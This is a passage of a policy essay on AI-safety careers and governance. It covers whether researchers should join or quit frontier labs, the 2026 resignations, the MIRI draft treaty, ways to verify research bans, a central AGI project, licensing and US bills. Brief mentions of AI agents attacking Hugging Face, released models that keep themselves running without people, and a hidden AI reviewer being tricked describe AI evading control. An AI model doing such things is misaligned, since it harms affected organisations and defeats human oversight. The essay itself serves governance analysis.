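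When skilled people are scarce, labs have vacancies they cannot fill, so the runner-up for one job takes another, and the field gains the candidate's entire output. Even without vacancies, the field loses less if the runner-up displaces someone at a second lab, who displaces someone at a third, than if the runner-up leaves AI. If each person is 90% as productive as the one who displaced them, and the fifth person displaced leaves AI, the field loses 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the candidate's output. The candidate's net contribution is then 41%.

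The replacement argument is thus most convincing for junior jobs with many good applicants, which are also the jobs with the least influence. It also weakens the case for joining, because if the runner-up for a safety job is 90% as good, the candidate adds only 10% of their output to safety research. The candidate can still offer a difference in character, such as being more willing to report a dangerous result, but the benefit of this has to outweigh whatever they add to capabilities.

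The argument also works less well for groups. Suppose a lab has 100 equally productive researchers and a queue of 40 suitable applicants, each 90% as productive. If one researcher quits, the lab loses 0.1% of its output. If 60 quit, it can replace only 40 of them, and its output falls by 24%. That is an average of 0.4% for each person who quits, four times the effect of one person quitting alone. Ellen similarly says that treating these jobs only as individual decisions is too narrow, since a protest works better when many people turn up.

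### Five capabilities researchers for one safety researcher

Training programmes and career advisers have a related problem, because some of the people they help will end up doing capabilities research. One suggestion is that gaining one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers would still be worthwhile, since the safety field is so much smaller.

Whether adding one safety researcher is worth adding five capabilities researchers depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. Known safety organisations have roughly 620 technical staff. If, for simplicity, safety research and a very powerful AI system are each ten years from completion, and progress is proportional to staff, one more safety researcher means safety research finishes about six days sooner. Adding five capabilities researchers to the 100,000 people in machine learning brings the powerful system only about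 four hours closer, so the trade looks excellent. But if the five join the 3,000 researchers assumed earlier for four frontier labs, the system arrives about six days sooner, and the gain and loss roughly cancel out.

The frontier figure seems more appropriate for people who go to work on the most advanced models. Limited computing power could make the trade better, since each extra researcher would then speed up the labs less. The trade could also be better under the replacement argument, if the five take jobs that others would have done almost as well. But the safety researcher may have taken someone else's job too. If all six displaced people who were 90% as good and who then left the field, both effects would shrink to a tenth of their size and the balance would stay the same.

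Helping more people into safety jobs is an easier way to improve the ratio. MATS found that safety organisations are short of supervisors, so a programme that trained supervisors might improve the ratio more than one that sent more beginners to the labs in the hope that some would come back.

### The dispute over "SURA"

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that companies which take the danger seriously must stop even if their rivals continue, that employees who take it seriously should quit even if they work on alignment, and that countries should restrict AI even if others do not. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a strategy with no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

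Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Alexander's argument in a long reply. Alexander thinks a pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on getting through without one. That would require labs with many staff who understand the danger. If those people quit, they might make a pause slightly more likely, but if it never came, the labs would have fewer staff who understand the danger.

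A little arithmetic shows why people who share most of their beliefs can disagree about this. Let q be the chance of a global pause, a the chance of survival with one and b the chance of survival without one. The overall chance of survival is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a campaign of resignations raises q by Δq and lowers b by Δb. Leaving out a very small term, it helps if

Δq × (a − b) > (1 − q) × Δb

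This example assumes a 10% chance of a pause and a 95% chance of survival with one. If the chance of survival without a pause is 75%, which is close to Alexander's overall view, a campaign that lowers it by one percentage point must raise the chance of a pause by at least 4.5 points to avoid reducing the overall chance of survival. If survival without a pause is only 20% likely, 1.2 points is enough. Someone who expects a disaster without a pause therefore has good reason to quit for a much smaller increase in the chance of a pause.

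Zvi agrees that humanity needs to prepare for the possibility that no pause happens, and considers this Alexander's best point. However, he doubts that resignations lower b, except in extreme cases. The labs would clearly be worse off if every cautious employee left, but a few prominent departures could alarm the remaining staff and push a lab to improve. He also thinks humanity as a whole can prepare for both outcomes while some people work on only one. Finally, he denies Alexander's claim that people in this part of the AI safety community had reached a consensus in favour of SURA.

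The two also disagree about personal responsibility. Zvi thinks helping to build something that might kill everyone looks plainly wrong under rule-based ethics, where some acts are wrong whatever their results. He does not hold strictly to such rules, and he accepts that someone might do it anyway after weighing the harms and benefits. But he rejects both the excuse that somebody else would do the same work and Alexander's comparison between working on frontier AI and using it. The replacement calculation cannot settle this disagreement, because it only estimates consequences.

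Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, attacked the optimism behind Alexander's position. Alexander had said that a really good effort without a global pause would have a better than 90% chance of success. Habryka called it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and guesses that it would be a little less than half that in such a favourable case. His estimate is therefore consistent with his other beliefs, but it rests on an earlier guess and gives little indication of how likely the favourable case is.

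They also disagreed about other countries. Habryka thought a government should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign lab from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alexander replied that this would matter only in the small share of possible futures where the US government takes alignment very seriously and China does not.

Zvi also thinks a very high estimate of the risk of disaster is reasonable. He argues that labs might carry out a workable plan badly, and that even well-aligned AI systems could lead to disaster if people have no good plan for what to do with them. An individual employee can judge the quality of their own lab's work more easily than they can predict the fate of humanity. Alexander's argument for staying is much stronger at a lab that listens to its safety staff than at one that ignores them.

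### Organising instead of quitting

Some employees who want to stay are considering organising. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports them and is looking into ways to do more. They may not need a formal union, because American labour law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. A company may not fire them for discussing demands or for striking over those conditions, though it can hire replacements during a strike. The law does not protect supervisors, who could include some of the senior researchers whose support would matter most.

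Many safety demands also concern working conditions. Employees could ask for whistleblower protections, outside audits or larger safety teams. They could also object to automating AI research, since it would automate their own jobs. That issue might attract colleagues with little interest in catastrophic risk. Employees who went on strike over a purely political demand would lose their legal protection, but a lab might still hesitate to fire dozens of researchers each worth tens of millions of dollars to it.

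An organised workforce could also counter competitive pressure between labs. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want a model design that makes the system's reasoning harder to monitor, because they fear that Anthropic will build one first. OpenAI's researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build it. American competition law gives workers more freedom to make agreements than it gives companies. But a court might not protect this agreement if the demand had nothing to do with working conditions, or if the two companies' leaders appeared to have arranged it. The agreement also wouldn't stop Meta or DeepSeek from building the design.

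This plan and the replacement argument cannot both apply to the same researcher. If a lab can easily replace someone, they add little to capabilities by taking the job, but they also achieve little by threatening to leave. The threat is powerful only if the lab can't replace them, and in that case they also add a lot to capabilities while they stay. An irreplaceable researcher who stays to have influence therefore needs to use it. That influence may not last, because a strike will do less harm to a lab that can give more of its research to AI agents.

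"Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by lab employees, is a much milder form of collective action. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories include the Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns that industry, government and society may need the option of gaining time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for one company to do so alone. Because senior executives signed it, the statement is poor evidence of what employees could win against their employers' wishes. An employee organisation could test that by setting its company a deadline to keep a specific promise, such as giving independent evaluators the same access as staff.

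Researchers could also stay and refuse capabilities work. In *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor objects that outsiders can't easily check such a plan and employees can easily use it to justify staying, whereas quitting is simple and visible to everyone. The discussion also raises the possibility that a company will tolerate the refusal until it can make firing the employee look like the employee's own fault.

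Staying and speaking out is also risky. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. Some advocates of organising believe that the accusation was false and that a union would have made the company more careful. Psst, a non-profit, gives legal advice to technology workers who are thinking of reporting wrongdoing or leaving. Getting this advice before complaining internally is safer, because a company can often work out that the person who complained also leaked.

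### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he moved because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he found the company's efforts sincere but came to believe that no company could build human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

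In the thread translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it is "happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models. His view is therefore closer to bargaining for a coordinated slowdown than to the strategy Alexander criticises.

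Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, counted more than 140 million views of Coxon's first post within about a day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Insider.gr. He kept his job at Anthropic, whereas Coxon, who had similar fears, quit.

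*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon resigned, which grew when the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. It is hard to say how much of this the resignation caused. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Amodei and other leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier" before Coxon left. Zvi's *The Curve Bends You* attributes the change of mood among lab employees and in Washington to a combination of the attack, the resignation and other events.

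Earlier departures suggest that the effect of Coxon's depended partly on timing. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* counts Coxon's departure as the twelfth, with the founding of Anthropic as the first. Eight were from OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Richard Ngo found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world. The labs kept racing after all these warnings. A researcher who hopes to repeat Coxon's effect would probably get much less attention in an ordinary month.

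His resignation did not visibly slow Anthropic either. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that by November the company had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and was selling shares on the stock market. This fits the replacement argument, at least for research output. Whatever Coxon achieved came from what he said publicly, and people listened partly because he had built these systems himself.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He was about to join METR. According to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), he calls on companies to disclose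 how close they are to AI that improves itself, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum safety standards and let independent assessors check that they do.

Benton stayed in AI safety when he took his experience from Anthropic to METR, which badly needs people who know how a lab works from the inside. Such a move may be better than either staying at the lab or retiring, as long as the lab keeps enough safety staff to act on what evaluators find.

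David Robinson left OpenAI in late September after three and a half years. He was in charge of transparency for its safety systems, according to Vedomosti's *Руководитель направления по безопасности OpenAI ушел в отставку* (2026), a narrower job than head of safety, as several headlines called him. He had overseen the framework OpenAI uses to assess dangerous capabilities and had written several safety reports. In an essay for The Atlantic, reported in Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he said he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for anything so ambitious. He concluded that companies also need pressure from outside.

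Robinson's account is useful evidence about influence from inside a lab, because he had a relevant and fairly senior job and still found change difficult. But it is one person's account, and OpenAI disputes the implication, saying that it is strengthening its safety practices as models improve and can stop training or delay a release when necessary. Some critics accuse people who resign publicly of taking part in a coordinated campaign for government intervention, which those people deny. Robinson hired a public relations firm but says the decision to speak was his own.

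Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports that OpenAI's head of Safety Systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left in 2026. The same list includes the chief revenue officer and the chief marketing officer, so it does not show that all these people left over safety. OpenAI also gained safety staff, including Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risks and joined from Anthropic, as Alberto notes. Moves like his change which lab has the expertise but not the size of the safety field. Counting resignations is therefore a poor way to measure how much safety research is going on, unless the count includes where people went and whom the labs hired instead.

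In October, Zvi's *AI #189* described a continuing "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their worries private spoke up because others had. The cascade included Robinson's resignation and a day of testimony in New York City. If he is right, early resignations matter more than later ones, because they show silent colleagues that others share their worries.

### Leavers who start new labs

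People can also leave a lab and continue frontier capabilities research elsewhere. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left to found it. One of them, Benjamin Mann, later said they had felt that safety was not the priority at OpenAI when it mattered most. Ellen writes that Anthropic then pitched investors on building a model ten times more capable. According to Alberto, OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic's wanted to stop OpenAI, and xAI's wanted to stop Anthropic.

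Suppose a lab has 1,000 capabilities researchers, of whom 200 are especially cautious. If 100 of the cautious ones leave to start a rival and the lab replaces them with less cautious people, its share of cautious researchers falls from 20% to 10%. There are now two labs, with 1,100 capabilities researchers between them. If the same 100 people had gone to work for evaluators or universities, the old lab would have lost just as many cautious researchers but would not have gained a competitor.

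A founder might answer that a careful competitor can raise standards everywhere. Anthropic has some evidence for this. It employed almost a third of the safety staff that Glass.ai counted at four frontier labs, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. But the founders' concern for safety did not exempt Anthropic from competition. Coxon thinks its staff understand the risks well but are racing to be first because they do not trust anyone else to behave responsibly.

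The pattern has become much more common. The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", independent AI research companies founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, or about $800 million each on average. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Star researchers from big technology companies founded many of the neolabs, but not all of these founders left over safety. Some neolabs may never come close to the frontier, so they should not all be counted as new competitors in a race.

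Some of these researchers certainly want to compete. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. A further $5 billion from Nvidia brought its total funding to $8 billion, according to The Economist. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a tool for customising models. People from outside the labs can start such companies too, as former employees of Epoch AI did when they founded Mechanize to automate the whole economy.

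A safety-minded researcher's next job therefore matters as much as the decision to leave. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion points out that former lab employees have an advantage in founding research non-profits because funders trust people with their experience. Former lab employees founded many well-known safety non-profits. But they can also use that reputation to raise billions of dollars for a new lab, so a researcher who leaves to slow the race may be offered a lot of money to rejoin it.

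## Rules that would limit who may do frontier research

Researchers who leave a frontier lab can raise money and start another, so resignations alone do not reliably reduce the number of labs. Governments could do so through a law or treaty that bans frontier capabilities research with a few monitored exceptions, moves it all into one central project, or allows it only under licence.

### A ban with monitored exceptions

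In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, intended to last until superintelligence can be developed safely, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for this capability before training a model, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

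The limits apply to the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, apart from authorised exceptions |
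| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Ban |

Many existing models took more computation to train than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in two years. Countries would have to keep any cluster larger than this in a declared facility open to inspectors.

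These limits would not stay effective for long on their own, because better methods let researchers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times the upper limit, it would fit under the limit in 4.2 years. After another 4.2 years, someone could train it in about a week on 16 unmonitored chips.

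The treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. Article VIII defines restricted research as work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make it harder to verify that countries are complying. It lists four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose models, including ways that need far less computation
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or evade the limits
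- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The definition covers more than machine learning, so researchers could not avoid it by inventing a different approach to AI. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

A new international technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" and "prohibited" work. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the body review it. Prohibited research would have to stop in every member country, and no member could fund, teach, host or publish it. The draft does not assign the four kinds of research to either class, so it could either let a closely watched group of labs keep working on better training methods or ban that work in all member countries.

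Every member country would have a representative in the division that interprets and revises these categories, and researchers could ask the division for changes. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have the final say. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto approval. The veto would prevent officials from extending a ban indefinitely on their own, but it would also let either government block a lasting restriction on a method its own labs had just discovered.

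### Three projects under Article VIII

A method for training a leading model with half the computation would probably count as restricted research. Article VIII covers methods that "dramatically reduce" the computation needed, without giving a number, but the commentary says the ban must cover any research that might make training more efficient. The broader wording is harder to evade through a series of small improvements, since ten improvements of 10% each would together cut the computation by about 65%, roughly what the whole field achieves in a year. But it could also make a criminal of a student who gets a small model to train slightly faster, even though her experiment would be too small to need approval.

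Article VIII does not mention training from human feedback. A company could use up to 10²³ FLOP to apply the technique to an older model, but above 10²² it would need approval and the technique would have to be on the treaty's list. Research to improve the technique is harder to classify. The definition seems to cover a project that makes a model better at long tasks of every kind, but not one that only makes it more polite. Ngo pointed out that human feedback often has both effects. It would make sense to treat this research as controlled and have reviewers check whether it raises general ability.

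The same problem affects other alignment research, because Article VIII has no general exemption for it. Scher and colleagues suggest a strong record in alignment as one condition for lifting the halt, so a ban that discouraged alignment researchers could last longer than necessary.

A model that marks tumours on scans is much easier to classify. The draft encourages such research, and the technical body could permit a supervised medical training run even above the upper limit. However, a lab might present general research as an application. Article VIII names scientific discovery as a permitted application, but a system that could make discoveries in any science could presumably do AI research too. Inspectors would therefore have to assess a system's abilities as well as its developers' description of it.

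In the United States, a ban on teaching and publishing might also be unconstitutional. Scher and colleagues compare it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private company produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the constitutional question.

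Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The treaty would end the United States' lead in AI and mean giving up some useful technology, and governments could abuse the powers to track researchers and chips. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. They also propose introducing the treaty in stages, starting with measures that build trust.

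### Finding people who break a ban

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could detect whatever research they decided to ban. The answer depends largely on how much computing power researchers need to test their ideas, how many people have the necessary skills, and how much of the work AI can do.

Much of this work requires little computing power. Scher cites a study which found that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 of these chips unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the value of some important innovations depends on the scale of training. To be sure that a method will improve a frontier model, researchers need a larger cluster, which is easier to detect.

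Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, few enough that governments could interview many of them and might notice if a group of leading researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs. He also guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. A cut to 10% would extend the 4.2 years in the earlier example to 42 years if progress slowed in proportion, but only to about 13 years if progress depended on the square root of effort.

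Automation could remove the advantage of having few people to watch. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections. A secret project that needs fewer people also has fewer potential informers. Assuming each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project, one with 100 people would have a 37% chance of staying secret. With ten people and many AI agents, the chance would be 90%.

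Scher lists 28 measures governments could use, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects. A government could offer informers money, or asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

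For companies that admit to working near the boundary, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read all of a lab's code and report to inspectors only whether it found banned research, which would protect the lab's other secrets. Inspectors would need proof that the lab had submitted all its code, and confidence that no one had tricked the AI reviewer. They could also check training runs in known data centres for unfamiliar methods. A group that had discovered a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would then risk exposure by using it on a large monitored cluster.

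That check fails if the group has a large secret data centre of its own, which Scher considers the hardest problem. He is unsure how well countries could verify a ban, and some of his measures need years of development. He also warns that governments could use them for surveillance or political repression. With today's tools, inspectors would probably learn much more about commercial labs than about a rival country's military programme. Each government would then have to decide whether to keep its own labs closed without being sure that the other side had done the same.

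### Acting while a ban is still possible

A government that waits for clearer evidence of danger may no longer be able to enforce a ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways this could happen, including chip smuggling, political lobbying by AI companies and a war between the United States and China. Barnett considers five of them almost impossible to reverse: continued improvement in algorithms, new approaches that need much less computation, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can keep themselves running without people.

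Creating a dangerous model is hard to reverse even if its developer keeps it private. A lab may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, so once the model exists, governments would have to monitor far smaller clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure other countries, because no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

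Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could do little harm themselves but could substantially help build a dangerous successor. By that definition, the deadline may be close or already past. Scher and colleagues' treaty allows people to keep using existing models because, in 2025, they thought these models could not obviously speed up progress towards superintelligence very much. METR's later estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this assumption doubtful. A treaty written now would probably have to monitor how people use the best existing models, as well as how they train new ones.

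How fast algorithms improve is also very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At a factor of 60, the imagined model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under the treaty's upper limit after about 13 months instead of 4.2 years.

Because no one can identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett recommends preparing for a halt without starting one. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing in few places, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own chips. This would concentrate the hardware without restricting who may do research. A university could still run its experiments, but it would need a cloud company's permission. That seems a modest drawback compared with the benefit of keeping a ban possible, and even governments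 that oppose a ban today could accept it.

### One central project

A government could also take over frontier research instead of stopping it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a single US project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether the government should create one. Only the project's staff and contractors could work on frontier models. The Defense Production Act might allow a president to enforce this by directing the necessary computing power to the project, but whether that would be feasible is disputed.

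Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, most of which are meant to get warnings to people who can act on them. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time its effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. According to her paper, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, these rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

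Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent disaster could halt a training run. Keeping it halted would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. She acknowledges that someone might use the power to sabotage the project, but a quick review by senior staff would limit the damage.

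A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each major step: starting to train a model, moving to the later stages of training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems or data. Before each vote, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Congress would give the board's decisions legal force. At OpenAI, by comparison, the company's leaders can reject a safety recommendation.

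This design depends heavily on the government's willingness to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can make a watertight safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, so she thinks pauses will probably be necessary. A single project would have no domestic rivals to overtake it during a pause. But a government that had created the project to beat China might replace a cautious board or persuade Congress to weaken it. Her plan therefore includes a geopolitics division to prepare for negotiations with rival countries and a team to develop ways to verify an international agreement.

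In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson ask whether centralisation is a good idea. A merger would remove most of the racing between Western companies, but also some useful competition, since rival labs have reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might reduce the racing while keeping those benefits.

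Concentrating research could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose that the leading American lab is 24 months from AGI, China is 30 months away, and pooling computing power makes the American project 20% faster. The project would then need 20 months, and its lead would grow from six months to ten, giving it more time to pause. But if China also sped up by 20%, it would need 25 months, and the American lead would shrink to five. With these invented figures, the United States would end up with a smaller lead than before if China sped up by more than about 15%. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, or China could try to disrupt it.

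It is similarly uncertain whether a central project would be more secure. If three labs each had an independent 10% chance of having a model's weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%, so a central project would be safer only if its own risk were below 27%. It would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would attract more determined attackers. Forethought adds that a central project could be easier to break into if it needed more people and buildings than the separate labs combined.

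The clearest drawback of a central project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor able to expose its abuses, and it would work closely with the president. The government could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby or buy media companies. But a later government could reverse these policies, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Mainly for this reason, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good.

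That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how well governments could regulate separate labs. If governments could not stop a reckless race, a central project with a strong board might still be better. Merging down to two or three labs would reduce racing while keeping some competition, and each could adopt most of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards.

### Permission for several labs

A licence could make such safeguards compulsory while allowing several labs to continue. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested licences for frontier AI, but a regulator would still have to decide which developers need one and what they must do to get it.

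Computing power is a convenient basis for deciding who must apply, because a company can estimate how much a training run will need before starting it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, in force until January 2025, used it for a milder rule that required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Like the treaty's limits, a fixed threshold would become weaker as algorithms improved, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it.

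A threshold based on revenue would exempt universities and small companies, and auditors already know how to check revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company such as Safe Superintelligence can do frontier research for years before selling anything. Counting what a company spends on research and computing would cover such companies.

Safety practice is a better basis for deciding who gets a licence. A regulator could require a lab to protect its model weights, admit outside evaluators, let staff halt a training run and show that it can contain its own tests. These requirements address the danger directly, but the regulator would need inspectors who understand the work, and labs could pay those people far more than it could. The most workable system would probably use computing power and spending to decide which labs must apply, then judge the applicants on their safety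 practice.

Licensing systems of this kind don't have to limit the number of labs, but the cost of complying might. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. Most of the companies that gave up would be small and far from the frontier, and in the racing model, closing the weakest lab does little to make the leader safer. Lower fees and public help with audits would reduce this effect without lowering the safety standard.

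A licence also has no force abroad, and it achieves little if the regulator never refuses one. Refusing would be especially hard if the lab supplied the army or much of the economy, or if officials feared that China would benefit. A law could help by stating in advance which failures require the regulator to suspend a licence.

### Laws that impose duties but not limits

American lawmakers have so far focused much more on what AI developers must do than on who may be a developer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the main federal bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, undergo independent audits and report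 serious incidents. The requirements would vary with the developer's size.

The licences in the bill are for the auditors. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, explains that the government would license competing organisations to verify developers' safety measures, and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. This would be a valuable addition, because audits do little good if companies can ignore the findings.

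The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that Congress could combine it with related bills for a vote in December.

All these bills come from a longer draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, a firm legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. The centre would evaluate models and write voluntary standards, so a developer could ignore the standards and carry on with its research. A later licensing law could make the standards compulsory.

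Another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). It too would regulate how developers work. The ability to shut a system down could help in an emergency, but only while the developer still controls every copy of the model.

Several states already have laws of this type. California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has rules on watermarks for AI-generated content. California, New York and Illinois also have safety laws for frontier models. For three years, or longer if Congress extended the period, the June draft would override state laws on how developers build models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office says the states' frontier safety rules would become federal ones.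 If Congress overrode the state laws without passing the FRONTIER Act, frontier developers could have fewer duties than they do now.
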